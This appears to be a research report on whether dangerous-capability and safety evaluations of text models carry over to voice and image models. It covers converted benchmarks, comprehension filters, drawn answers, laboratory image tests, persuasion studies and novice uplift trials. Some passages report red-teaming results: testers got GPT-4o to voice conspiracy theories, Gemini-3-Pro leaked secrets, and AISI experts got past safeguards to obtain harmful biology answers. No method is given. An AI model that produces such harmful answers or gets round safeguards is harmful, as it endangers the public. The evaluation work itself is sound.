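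When Billa compared Ultravox with a different language model, the two agreed noticeably less on commonsense questions. A tester could easily have mistaken that drop for an effect of speech. However, speech models don't always behave like a transcript pipeline. Qwen2-Audio diverged from its own language model even when the words contained everything needed for the task.

*Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024), by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is an early published comparison of reasoning accuracy in text and speech. The company converted 1,000 reasoning questions into speech with 23 synthetic voices. Accuracy was 92% with text in and out, 74% with text in and speech out, and 66% with speech in and out. A pipeline that transcribed the question, had GPT-4o answer in text, and read out the answer was almost as accurate as text alone.

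The pipeline result suggests that the clips were clear and that most of the loss came from the voice model. But the 92% and the 66% came from different versions of GPT-4o, so the model changed along with the modality. Outsiders often can't avoid this. Wang and colleagues, for example, have no text scores for GPT-4o-Audio because the version they tested didn't support text input. The developer is the one claiming that the verdict carries over, and it can usually run all four conditions internally.

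Clean audio can also make a voice model look better than it would in noisy conditions. Billa found that, on one sentiment task, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat a Whisper pipeline by 2 points in quiet conditions but trailed it by 5.6 points when background voices were as loud as the speaker. A capability verdict should still use the clean result, because someone seeking dangerous help can find a quiet room.

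### Leaving out what the model misheard

Some testers add a *comprehension check*, which removes items the model seems not to have understood. Without this step, a model that misheard a request for a weapon and talked about gardening would be scored as safe. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 1,400 unsafe prompts in text and in speech, using a single synthetic voice. A judge model decided whether each answer showed that the model had understood the question, and the researchers scored safety only for answers that did.

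The researchers then calculated *cross-modal safety inconsistency*, the relative worsening in safety from text to speech. It was about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal. A relative figure doesn't show how many more harmful answers people would get, and the models gave risky or harmful answers to only about 11% and 10% of the prompts they had understood. The safety scores also look less reliable than the comprehension check they depend on. In a sample checked by one of the researchers, the judge's labels matched the researcher's 96% of the time for comprehension but only 68% of the time for safety.

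Aloufi and colleagues' judge counts a refusal as a sign that the model understood the question if the refusal relates to it, which makes sense for a safety test. In a capability test, the same check could discard genuine failures. A model that recognizes every word of a chemistry question but lacks the chemistry knowledge to answer it may ramble, and the judge could classify the answer as a mishearing. Asking the model to repeat the question first, then comparing its words with the original, would test speech recognition more directly.

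Removing items can distort the comparison with text. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model answers 60 correctly in text and 45 in speech. It mishears 20 of the questions, and answers eight of those correctly in text and two in speech.

| Items counted | Text | Speech | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 in both modalities | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| The same 80 in both modalities | 65% | 54% | 11 points |
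| All 100 in text, only 80 in speech | 60% | 54% | 6 points |

The last row is a mistake because it compares two different sets of questions. The first two rows are legitimate. The first covers the whole test as the model received it, and the second covers only the questions the model recognized correctly. A developer should publish both, along with the removed items.

The clips removed by a transcription filter are unlikely to be a random sample. Wang and colleagues discarded any synthetic clip in which Whisper got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 6.8% of the Indian English clips and 9.2% of the African English ones, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% of the clips in each variety of Chinese. In a biology test, the same filter would probably remove questions full of organism and reagent names, and those questions may matter most.

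### Where speech lowers scores

Recent studies report both very small and very large gaps between text and speech. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) converted items from five text benchmarks into speech, covering mathematics, science, web research, long documents and factual recall. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 customer-service tasks into phone calls.

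| What the test measured | Text | Speech | Same model in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o avoiding unsafe answers (OpenAI) | 95% | 93% | Yes |
| Gemini-3-Pro refusing harmful requests (Wang and colleagues) | 82.5% | 92.1% | Yes |
| Gemini-3-Pro leaking secrets (Wang and colleagues) | 23.9% | 77.7% | Yes |
| Reasoning questions (Artificial Analysis) | 92% | 66% | No, two versions of GPT-4o |
| Competition mathematics (Lin and colleagues) | 74.8% | 6.1% | No, GPT-5 and GPT-realtime |
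| Customer-service tasks (Ray and colleagues) | 85% | 31–51% | No, GPT-5 and three voice models |

The large falls in ability all come from comparing different models. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of modality, and their results show how much the choice of text model matters. GPT-4o, an older text model, scored 10.4% on the same mathematics questions, so the voice model trailed it by about four points rather than 69.

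The researchers also built a system in which GPT-5 worked out the answer and a second model put it into speech. It scored 59.1% on the mathematics, far above any of the voice models but below GPT-5 in text. On the long-document questions, which often require an exact string of text, it got almost nothing right. A spoken product can therefore do very well on one kind of task and fail at another, depending on what its component models pass to each other.

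Speech may still reduce a model's ability to solve hard problems. Lin and colleagues suggest that a live voice model has to start talking before it has finished reasoning and can't take back what it has said, whereas a text model can revise its work first. That would explain why GPT-realtime did relatively better on factual recall, where it scored 27.4% against GPT-5's 48.3%. But the two are different models, which could also explain the pattern. Billa compared Ultravox with the same language model given transcripts and found no significant difference on commonsense questions.

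Any performance gap between speech and text is also shrinking quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* now lists several voice models at around 99% on the reasoning questions on which GPT-4o's voice version scored 66% in 2024. Sierra, the customer-service AI company behind τ-Voice, reports that the best voice score on its tasks rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text models. A developer that relied on models being less capable in speech would have to check again with every new voice model.

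These results moderately support a verdict of low capability. If the parent fell well short of the threshold in text and the same model does no better in speech, there is good reason to think speech hasn't added ability. The tester should still look for individual dangerous tasks where the model did better in speech, since a lower average can hide them.

Tests converted word for word from text also leave out any danger that lies in the sound rather than the words. Wang and colleagues had a child's voice ask how to use a power drill, a harmless question in writing. GPT-4o-Audio answered such questions directly every time. Gemini-3-Pro responded with appropriate caution in 39.5% of cases, but in 85% when the researchers added a written note that the speaker was a child.

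### Long tasks with tools

Short factual questions convert well to speech, but many catastrophic-risk tests are much longer. In GPT-4o's hacking test, the model could use software tools for up to 30 rounds in each attempt, reading the output and correcting its code as it went. The autonomy tests included tasks such as setting up another language model on a cloud server. A tester could read out the opening instructions, but everything after that would still be text. Reading pages of terminal output aloud would only make the test harder, and no attacker would choose to work that way.

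Ray and colleagues found a sensible way to convert such tasks. A simulated customer speaks to the model, which does the work with ordinary text-based tools. The grader checks whether the final state of the database is correct, and what the model said along the way matters much less. The voice models completed 31–51% of tasks on clean calls and 26–38% when the researchers added noise, varied accents and interruptions. The researchers reviewed 91 failures and attributed 79–90% of them to the voice model rather than to the simulated caller.

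Many failures begin with a small error. Sierra reports that once a model mishears a name or email address, it can't verify the customer, and every later step fails. If a task depended on 30 exact strings and the model heard each correctly 97% of the time, it would hear all of them correctly in about 40% of attempts (0.97³⁰). Asking callers to spell things out helps, and Ray and colleagues told the models to ask. But file paths, passwords and genetic sequences are harder to convey in speech than email addresses, and a person who can type will paste them in instead. If a model fails a hacking task because it misheard a file path, the failure isn't evidence about its ability to hack.

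A voice system's score can depend more on the model it delegates work to than on the voice model itself. On a newer version of the customer-service test, Artificial Analysis lists GPT-Live-1 at 74.5% when Astra does the delegated work at medium effort, and at 59.3% when Sol, another OpenAI model, does it at low effort. On the short reasoning questions, the two combinations scored 90.1% and 89.0%, so a developer that converted only short questions would have seen almost no difference between them.

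For a voice model that delegates to other models, the text results of the strongest model it can call are therefore a better starting point for evaluating hacking and autonomy than a spoken version of the whole test. The developer can give the instructions for a sample of tasks by voice, leave the tools in text, and check whether the combined system succeeds at any task that the stronger model failed alone.

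The biology evaluations vary more in how easily they convert to speech. OpenAI gave GPT-4o written questions on laboratory troubleshooting, which a tester could read aloud. The model's 69% was a consensus score over ten attempts, so the spoken version would need ten attempts as well. Text-to-speech software can't convert OpenAI's experiment with experts and novices, because the experiment measures what people can do with the model's help. A spoken version would need new participants who talk to the model.

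## Converting text evaluations into images

A tester can turn a text evaluation into an image evaluation in two ways. For a model that has gained vision, the tester puts the question in a picture and the model replies in text. For an image generator, the tester types the question and the model draws its answer.

### Drawing the answer

OpenAI used the drawing method for ChatGPT Images 2.5. Its system card, dated 8 September 2026, covers two image models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. This time OpenAI used its argument that image models can't run code only for self-improvement, and tested the models on biology and cybersecurity:

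1. It took evaluations that it already used for language models.
2. For each task, it told the image model to produce a picture containing a visible reasoning scratchpad and a final answer.
3. It graded only the final answer in the picture, using the evaluation's original criteria.

The model can work through a problem in the scratchpad, much as a language model writes out its steps before answering. Neither model crossed the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI still kept its biological safeguards for a High model, but it describes no similar precaution for cybersecurity, so the test matters more there.

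OpenAI gives no scores, so an outsider can't tell whether the models just missed the thresholds or got nearly everything wrong. It doesn't name the evaluations or report how many questions they contained, how many attempts the models had, or what score would have counted as High. It also omits most of the details needed to judge the elicitation, including whether the tested versions refused dangerous questions, whether they could search or reason in text first, what image quality they used, and who or what read the answers off the pictures. Refusals could matter a great deal, because in the public product a separate check can block a request before the image model receives it. If OpenAI tested through that check, it may have counted blocked questions as wrong answers.

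### Why a drawn answer might be wrong

A model may draw a wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge, because the picture left it too little room to work the answer out, or because it had the right answer but drew the letters badly. Bad lettering limits what a user gets from a single picture, but the user can try again or pay for a higher quality setting. A wrong answer gives lasting support to a verdict that the model is too weak to be dangerous only if the model lacked the knowledge.

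Hong and Zhou (2026) ran a test similar to OpenAI's, but with harmless questions, and published the scores in *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*. They first had image models copy passages of 64 to 512 words, and dropped two models whose lettering was too poor. The remaining models had to draw their reasoning steps and a final answer. The table compares GPT-Image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, with the language model GPT-5.2 answering in text.

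| Questions | GPT-5.2, in text | GPT-Image-2, drawn |
|---|---|---|
| School science | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 87.0% | 82.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 93.4% | 72.8% |

The gap is largest in mathematics, which needs the most working. This is consistent with images having too little room for the working, but the comparison is between different models, and GPT-Image-2 may simply be worse at mathematics. Lettering errors could also contribute. When GPT-Image-2 copied passages, its error rate was about 5% for characters but 28% for words, so many words contained a small error. Such errors matter little in ordinary words, but one in a DNA sequence or a line of code can make the whole answer wrong.

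The quality setting can matter more than the choice of model. Hong and Zhou found that GPT-Image-1.5 got 1.1% of the mathematics questions right at low quality and 52.0% at medium. On school science, which needs little step-by-step working, it scored slightly higher at low quality (98.0%) than at medium (94.5%). About two-thirds of the low-quality pictures were fully readable, so illegible text doesn't explain the low mathematics score. A developer who tested only at low quality would have wrongly concluded that the model could hardly do mathematics.

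Another way to draw out more ability is to let the model use several pictures. Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, trained small image models with no text component. In one type of puzzle, the model had to do a sum, count dots and paint the matching region. It solved 98.1% of these puzzles when it drew its working over a series of pictures, each building on the last, and 29.2% when it had to answer in a single picture. These are tiny models solving toy problems, but a developer could easily try the same approach on a commercial image model.

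### Reasoning before the drawing starts

Chu and colleagues also tested existing image generators. They gave each one a picture of a card with a printed question and an empty answer box, and told it to complete the card. The tasks ranged from copying a string of characters to arithmetic and factual questions. GPT-Image-2.5 got 98.0% right, so it has little trouble drawing short answers.

But the answers may have come from a language model, which many of these products use to rewrite the user's request before the image generator starts drawing. Chu and colleagues couldn't switch off the rewriting in GPT-Image-2.5, but they could in Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro, whose score then fell from 91.7% to zero. When they deleted only the answer from the rewritten request in the related Qwen-Image-2.1, its score fell from 86.0% to zero. In both Qwen systems, the language model solved the problem and the image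 generator copied out the result.

If GPT-Image-2.5 works the same way, the scratchpad in OpenAI's test may only have illustrated reasoning that took place elsewhere. One of Hong and Zhou's results offers some support for this. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image drew the right final answer to 98% of the science questions, although their automated grader judged only 32% of its drawn steps to be valid.

The score for drawn answers would then depend mostly on which language model prepares the request and how long it can think. A verdict based on that score covers the combination OpenAI tested, and OpenAI would need to review it if it put a stronger language model in front of the same image generator. If OpenAI tested the image generator with no language model, it measured a component that people don't use on its own. In either case, the language model's text verdict is a natural starting point, as it is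 for a voice model that delegates its work.

### Copying a known answer

A tester can separate these causes with two controls. The first is to give the model the correct answer and ask it only to draw that answer. If it can't, the problem is its drawing ability. The second is to ask the language model the same questions in text, which shows whether it knows the answers. Chu and colleagues used both controls with several models that produce both text and images.

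| Model | Right answer in text | Draws an answer it has been given | Draws its own answer directly | Draws its own answer after reasoning in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova | 96.7% | 99.7% | 18.7% | 96.0% |
| InternVL-U | 49.3% | 1.3% | 0% | 12.0% |
| Emu3.5 | 34.3% | 27.0% | 0% | 0.5% |

SenseNova can work out the answers and draw them, so its 18.7% result reflects having no chance to reason in text first. InternVL-U can work out about half the answers but draws badly. Emu3.5 has trouble with both, and reasoning first hardly helps because its image generator doesn't receive the answer worked out in text.

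The copying control can give misleading results. InternVL-U drew only 1.3% of the answers researchers supplied, but 24% of those it had reached in its own reasoning. A tester should therefore try several ways of supplying the answer before attributing a failure to poor lettering.

The two controls also roughly predict the drawn score. Let *k* be the share of questions the model answers correctly in text, and *c* the share of those answers it can copy into a picture. If nothing else goes wrong, the drawn score should be about *k* × *c*. For SenseNova this gives 0.967 × 0.997, or 96.4%, and the model scored 96.0%.

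Suppose a model gets 60% of a biology test right in text and correctly copies 90% of those answers into images. It should then score about 54% when it answers the test in images. If it scores only 30%, something other than knowledge or lettering explains the 24-point gap, perhaps refusals or too little room to reason. The tester should find the cause before treating the 30% as a measure of the model's ability. The copying control has to use the test's own answers, because a multiple-choice letter is much easier to draw than a genetic sequence.

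### What the final answer leaves out

Even with good controls, a short-answer test can't measure how much a diagram helps, and that help is what worried the expert who reviewed ChatGPT Images 2.0. If two image models gave the same final answers but only one included a clear, labelled drawing, OpenAI's method would score them equally, because OpenAI didn't grade the scratchpad, where a useful diagram might appear.

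Grading only the final answer can also make a model look more helpful than it is. A novice who followed Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image's drawn steps would often go wrong even when the model's final answer was right.

High refers to real-world help, so the pass mark on a text evaluation is only an estimate of the score that corresponds to that much help, and these problems may make the estimate wrong for drawings. Suppose the pass mark is 60% and a model can copy 80% of its correct answers into a picture. The model would have to know 75% of the answers to score 60% in drawn form, so keeping the same mark would be too lenient. Lowering it to 48% would correct for the lettering errors.

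Correcting for the help that comes from the picture itself is much harder. A developer would need to know how much more a novice can achieve with a model that draws, and a quiz doesn't measure that. A high score on drawn answers is still good evidence of danger, because it shows that the knowledge reaches the user. A low score, with the controls in place, is decent evidence that the image model is no better than its text parent as a source of short answers, but weak evidence that it is below High.

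### Putting the question in a picture

When a model gains vision, a tester can give it the same question as text and as a picture of that text. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven models. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 30 models on 1,500 questions, some of which included a separate image in both the text and picture versions.

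| Model and test | Question as text | Question as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, general knowledge (Sun and colleagues) | 92.3% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.2, graduate-level science (Sun and colleagues) | 81.3% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, school mathematics (Sun and colleagues) | 93.6% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2, questions about scientific papers (Sun and colleagues) | 51.9% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.2, mixed questions (Liu and colleagues) | 69.5% | 57.8% |
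| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, mixed questions (Liu and colleagues) | 81.9% | 80.3% |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 30.7% on mathematics problems shown as pictures, although it could read them. When Sun and colleagues had it transcribe the picture and then answer from its own transcript, it scored 94.8%. When it answered directly from the picture, it mostly skipped its working, and its average answer shrank from 617 characters to 32. A little extra training on its own written solutions raised its score from pictures to 92.7%. A tester who relied on the original picture score would have badly underestimated the model.

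Converting text to images doesn't lower accuracy by a fixed amount, even for a single model. GPT-5.2 lost 1.4 points on Sun and colleagues' general-knowledge test but 13 points on Liu and colleagues' knowledge questions without a separate image. Both teams drew on the same benchmark, but they selected different questions and rendered the text differently. Sun and colleagues found that changing only the font could shift accuracy by up to 38 points, and that handwriting lowered it most. They contrast this with van Sprang and colleagues (2025), who found that font had no effect on whether models answered consistently across modalities. The findings may differ because a model can give the same wrong answer in every modality.

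GPT-5.2 did much better on scientific papers when it was given images instead of text, which makes this result the most important one for the inheritance argument. Sun and colleagues used images of the original pages and removed questions that depended on figures or tables. They suggest that models do well on such pages because they saw many similar ones in training. Whatever the reason, a text score isn't always an upper limit on what a model can do with images. A developer could check this for biology by giving the model scanned protocols as well as their extracted text.

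Pictures of objects are harder for models than pictures of words. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced some words in exam questions with images of the things they named, such as playing cards. All 42 models tested did worse, by an average of 19.6 points. Models built to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5. The drop was much smaller when the images showed the words themselves.

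As with speech, a lower score with pictures of text is not very reassuring if the user can type the text instead. This doesn't apply when the user has a photograph they don't know how to describe.

### Laboratory images

Biologists often have to interpret images, such as those of gels or cell cultures, to tell what went wrong in an experiment. In the July 2026 version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of the 279 questions require images. When the AI company Reflection tested its language model Beam, it used only the other 107. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for human experts, and Reflection warned that the result doesn't apply to the full test. Reflection's other three biology knowledge tests were also text-only, so Beam answered 503 different questions in total, all without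 images.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, also gives results for only the text part of the virology test, which has 101 questions in the version used. Leaving out the image questions makes sense when a model can't process images. But if a developer later adds vision, it has to run those questions, which make up 62% of the July version, for the first time.

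Vision might help a novice in a way that text can't. An expert can type that a gel has an unexpected band, but a beginner may not know which feature matters and can only send the photograph. The added risk depends on how well the model reads such images. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 161 tasks written by professional scientists, using images such as gels, microscope pictures and plasmid maps. The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, got only 26.5% right, although scientists in the relevant fields found the tasks straightforward. Depending on the model, 83–93% of the errors came from misreading or misinterpreting the image, and far fewer from mistakes in arithmetic or science.

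These scores suggest that, in August 2026, difficulty reading images limited what vision could add to a model's knowledge of biology. The limit varied by task, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 43.5% on evolutionary trees but 15.9% on counting and measuring cells. Lau and colleagues couldn't score Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards blocked most of the requests, so they may have missed a more capable model. As with weaknesses in speech, a developer who relies on a model's weakness in reading images has to keep re-testing it, even if the model's score on written biology questions stays the same.

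## Tests built for the new modality

A converted test keeps the original's questions, so it can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for in text. A *modality-native test* starts from what people can do only in the new modality or do differently there. It takes more work to build because the designer has no ready-made questions, answer key or pass mark.

### From a feature to a task

The designer lists what the modality adds, works out how each addition could help someone cause harm, and builds a task that would reveal that help. The tasks below are examples.

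| What the modality adds | Possible route to harm | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and emotion | A voice persuades or deceives people more than the same words on a page | People hear or read the same message, and researchers measure how far their opinions move |
| Interruptions | The model drops a refusal when the caller talks over it | Testers compare refusals on calls with and without interruptions |
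| Hands-free guidance | A novice completes laboratory work while both hands are busy | Novices attempt a harmless procedure with typed or spoken help |
| A live camera | A novice gets help with a fault they can't describe | Novices either show the model a faulty set-up or describe it |
| Diagrams | A drawing clears up a step that written instructions left vague | Novices assemble harmless apparatus from a drawing or from text |

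Most of these tasks need a comparison group that uses text. Without one, researchers might learn that a voice model helps people but not whether the voice contributes. Since real users can usually still type, the most realistic comparison is between text alone and text plus the new modality, with the second group free to ignore the voice if they find typing easier.

A list like this can include only what its writers think of, so developers also use *red teaming*, in which people or programs search for harmful behaviour instead of running a fixed test. OpenAI turned some of what its red teamers found in GPT-4o into measured tests. For GPT-Live, OpenAI also drew on how people had used its older voice product.

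### Is the voice persuasive?

GPT-4o's red teamers got the model to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. Text models had the same weakness, but the testers worried that people would find falsehoods more convincing when spoken, especially if the model was told to sound emotional or emphatic.

OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o was on more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Some listened to an audio clip from GPT-4o or a human, and others held a conversation with one or the other. OpenAI then measured changes in their hypothetical party preferences. GPT-4o's clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human clips, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations. A week later, the effect was 0.8% for GPT-4o's conversations and −0.72% for its clips, so there was little sign of lasting change.

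The method was good because OpenAI set its thresholds in advance, measured the effect on people instead of grading the model's words, and checked again after a week. By those thresholds, voice was low risk and text barely reached medium.

The text and voice ratings came from different experiments. For text, OpenAI measured opinions on selected political topics and compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the writers overall, though it did better in three of twelve comparisons. For voice, OpenAI measured party preference and compared the model with a human voice, which may be harder to match than an article.

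Suppose human articles move opinion by 4 points and the model's articles by 5, while human conversations move it by 10 points and the model's by 6.5. The model is then more persuasive than humans in text and much less persuasive than them in voice, even though its voice moves opinion more than its text does. To find out whether speaking adds persuasive power, OpenAI would have needed a group that read the same words GPT-4o spoke. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o's voice was no more persuasive than a person's, but weak evidence about how that voice compared with GPT-4o's own text.

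### Real callers and invented ones

OpenAI tested GPT-Live on synthetic prompts it wrote from its safety policies. It also used a set of difficult prompts taken from recordings that users had agreed to share. The scores below are for GPT-Live-1 and the model it replaced, and higher is safer.

| Category | Real users, old model | Real users, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic, old model | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 |
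|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Across these six categories, the average gain was about 22 points on synthetic prompts and 4 points on real ones. On emotional reliance, which concerns people becoming too dependent on the model, scores rose on synthetic prompts but fell on real ones. OpenAI reports that the fall is not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. Still, a developer with only the synthetic set would have seen a clear improvement in every category.

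OpenAI explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep pushing. Synthetic prompts can cover situations that rarely appear in recordings, which is a strong reason to use them for catastrophic risk, since very few callers ask for help with a weapon. But prompts written from a policy can only cover what the policy's writers foresaw, and those writers are most likely to miss something when the modality is new.

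OpenAI also built the set of real recordings around cases the older models had not handled ideally, which favours any new model. If two equally safe models each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other, then on the prompts the older one failed, it scores zero and the newer one scores 90%. The bias here was probably much smaller, because the older model still scored between 0.74 and 0.96, but some of the gain on real prompts may come from how they were selected.

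It is also unclear whether the model received the real recordings as audio. OpenAI lists its steps for these examples as "transcribe the audio, generate the model's response, and evaluate that response". The transcript may have been only for the grader, or it may have been the model's input. If it was the input, the test captured how people phrase things when they talk, but not their tone, accent, hesitation or background noise. For the synthetic set, OpenAI states that it used audio as the input.

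Neither set covers biology or hacking, so the results bear only slightly on whether GPT-Live could help with a catastrophe.

### An expert looks at the pictures

The expert review of ChatGPT Images 2.0 was much closer to the catastrophic-risk question. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts or pictures, or the share that the bioweapons expert thought might help a novice. There was only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether another would have agreed. The expert was also estimating how a novice would fare with the pictures, and OpenAI doesn't report giving them to any novices.

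The converted tests that OpenAI ran on the two ChatGPT Images 2.5 models put both below High, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the newer models are less dangerous. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Images 2.5 as better at accurate, well-laid-out infographics, the kind of picture it had asked the expert to check. OpenAI has published only two of the four results needed for a clean comparison:

| Model | Expert review of pictures | Converted text tests |
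|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | Some pictures could potentially help a novice | None reported |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | None reported | Below High |

The two methods could give different results for the same model. Expert reviewers look for any dangerous picture, whereas a test score averages over many questions. Suppose an expert finds 3 worrying pictures out of 60, and the same model gets 45% on a written test with a pass mark of 60%. Both results can be right, because the model may be unreliable in general and still draw a few things very well.

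The expert also judged the whole picture, not just the final answer in it. The bar for the expert's finding was lower than the High threshold, because a picture might give some help on a harmful task without enabling a novice to create a known threat.

Of the missing results, an expert review of ChatGPT Images 2.5 would be the more useful one for OpenAI to add. Expert review is the test that found a problem, and this would repeat it on models that draw better.

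### Novices in the laboratory

The most direct test is to watch novices try to do the work. OpenAI planned such a test of GPT-4o with Los Alamos National Laboratory before it had released the model's live voice. The study was to assess how the model could help people with physical laboratory tasks through vision and voice. R&D World quoted OpenAI's example of a user who shows the equipment to the camera and asks about it instead of writing a description.

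*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that followed, in which ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had only the internet. The other five also had ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model, and typed their questions to it without using voice or a camera. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. Chance could easily produce that difference in groups so small, and experts helped people who got stuck.

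While designing the study, the researchers let volunteers try a version of ChatGPT with video and audio, expecting it to suit beginners better than text. The volunteers generally found it distracting and went back to text instructions. The model also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. These problems seemed to go away with o1, but the researchers had changed both the model and the modality, so the imaginary buttons may have come from a weaker model and not from voice or video. The researchers don't say how many volunteers tried it. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (July 2025) described the finished experiment, so these observations are at least a year older than GPT-Live.

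*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by the research organisation Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

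So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a higher share of the group with AI completed the step. A trial of voice or camera help should also score individual steps, because too few people may finish for it to detect a difference in overall success.

The trial compared people with and without AI, so it can't isolate the effect of a modality, but it does offer some clues about images. About 60% of the people with AI uploaded pictures for the models to analyse, and Hong and colleagues found no link between the number of uploads and success at growing cells. But the novices chose when to upload, and if those in trouble sent more pictures, that could hide a benefit. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers suspects that it will take more data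 to know whether images help.

Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn skills such as sterile technique, or judging whether cells look healthy, better by watching a demonstration than by reading text. If so, a model that can watch or demonstrate might help where the text models of 2025 could not. That would undermine the assumption that a new modality gives people no extra help.

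Another explanation for the low success rate is that many participants planned their experiments wrongly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks in November 2026. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, only 29 used the right pieces and a method that could work, and 12 of those succeeded. About half had made a planning mistake that would have caused the experiment to fail even with skilled lab work. The AI models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

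Speech would do little for someone choosing DNA sequences, who can paste them into a text box. But as better text models remove errors in choosing sequences, more of the remaining difficulty may lie in work done with the hands and eyes. A trial of voice or camera help should focus on that work and use current models.

The best sign that a camera helps comes from outside biology. In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025), novices in a cleanroom ran an etching process while wearing a headset that combined live video with displayed guidance, and they performed at an expert level within a single session. Novices with only the equipment manual failed to finish, or even start, in the time the expert took. The study compared the headset with a manual, not a text model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the video.

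Testing the model alone is cheaper. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes questions built from problems novices meet in the lab, such as contamination or an instrument reading they can't interpret. Each question combines an image with text worded the way a novice would ask. Models first beat experts on these questions in mid-2025.

That seems to conflict with Lau and colleagues' finding that the best models in August 2026 got only 26.5% of their laboratory image tasks right. The tests may measure different skills, since a model can give sensible advice about a contaminated dish without being able to count the colonies in it. Image selection also matters, and OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, warns that benchmarks built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the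 ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

A good score on such questions doesn't show that a novice can act on the answers. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people using only the internet. The Active Site trial found no comparable increase in people's ability to carry out such work.

No developer could run a trial on that scale for every release. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and more than a year's work for a team of four, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The post suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted, and notes that most of the costs are fixed, so including another model adds little to the total. Adding a group that uses voice or a camera should also add little, apart from the cost of the extra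 participants.

### What red teaming can prove

A single counterexample refutes the assumption that a new modality opens no new route to harm. A red teamer's success counts as a counterexample only if it depends on the new modality. GPT-4o's spoken conspiracy theories don't qualify on their own, because text models would produce them too. The tester should therefore repeat the attempt in text.

Testers also have to check that the model's help is real. AISI cautions that a model's willingness to answer a dangerous request doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. Someone with the right expertise has to check the answer if the parent model's verdict rests on weak capability. If the verdict rests on safeguards, getting accurate and dangerous help past them is enough to undermine it.

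When testers find nothing, the result is much harder to interpret. AISI tested the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a method that got harmful biology answers from the older system across a wide range of requests, and more than seven hours to find one for the newer system. A team that gave each system one hour would have called the newer one secure. AISI has found such a method for every system it has tested.

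Access matters as much as effort. OpenAI ran GPT-4o's red teaming in four phases, with testers who between them spoke 45 languages.

| Phase | Testers | What they could use | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Speech and text, in and out | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | The same, plus images as input | Single and longer |
| 3 | 65 | The same, plus images as output | Longer |
| 4 | 65 | The phone app, with live audio and video in and speech out | Longer, in real time |

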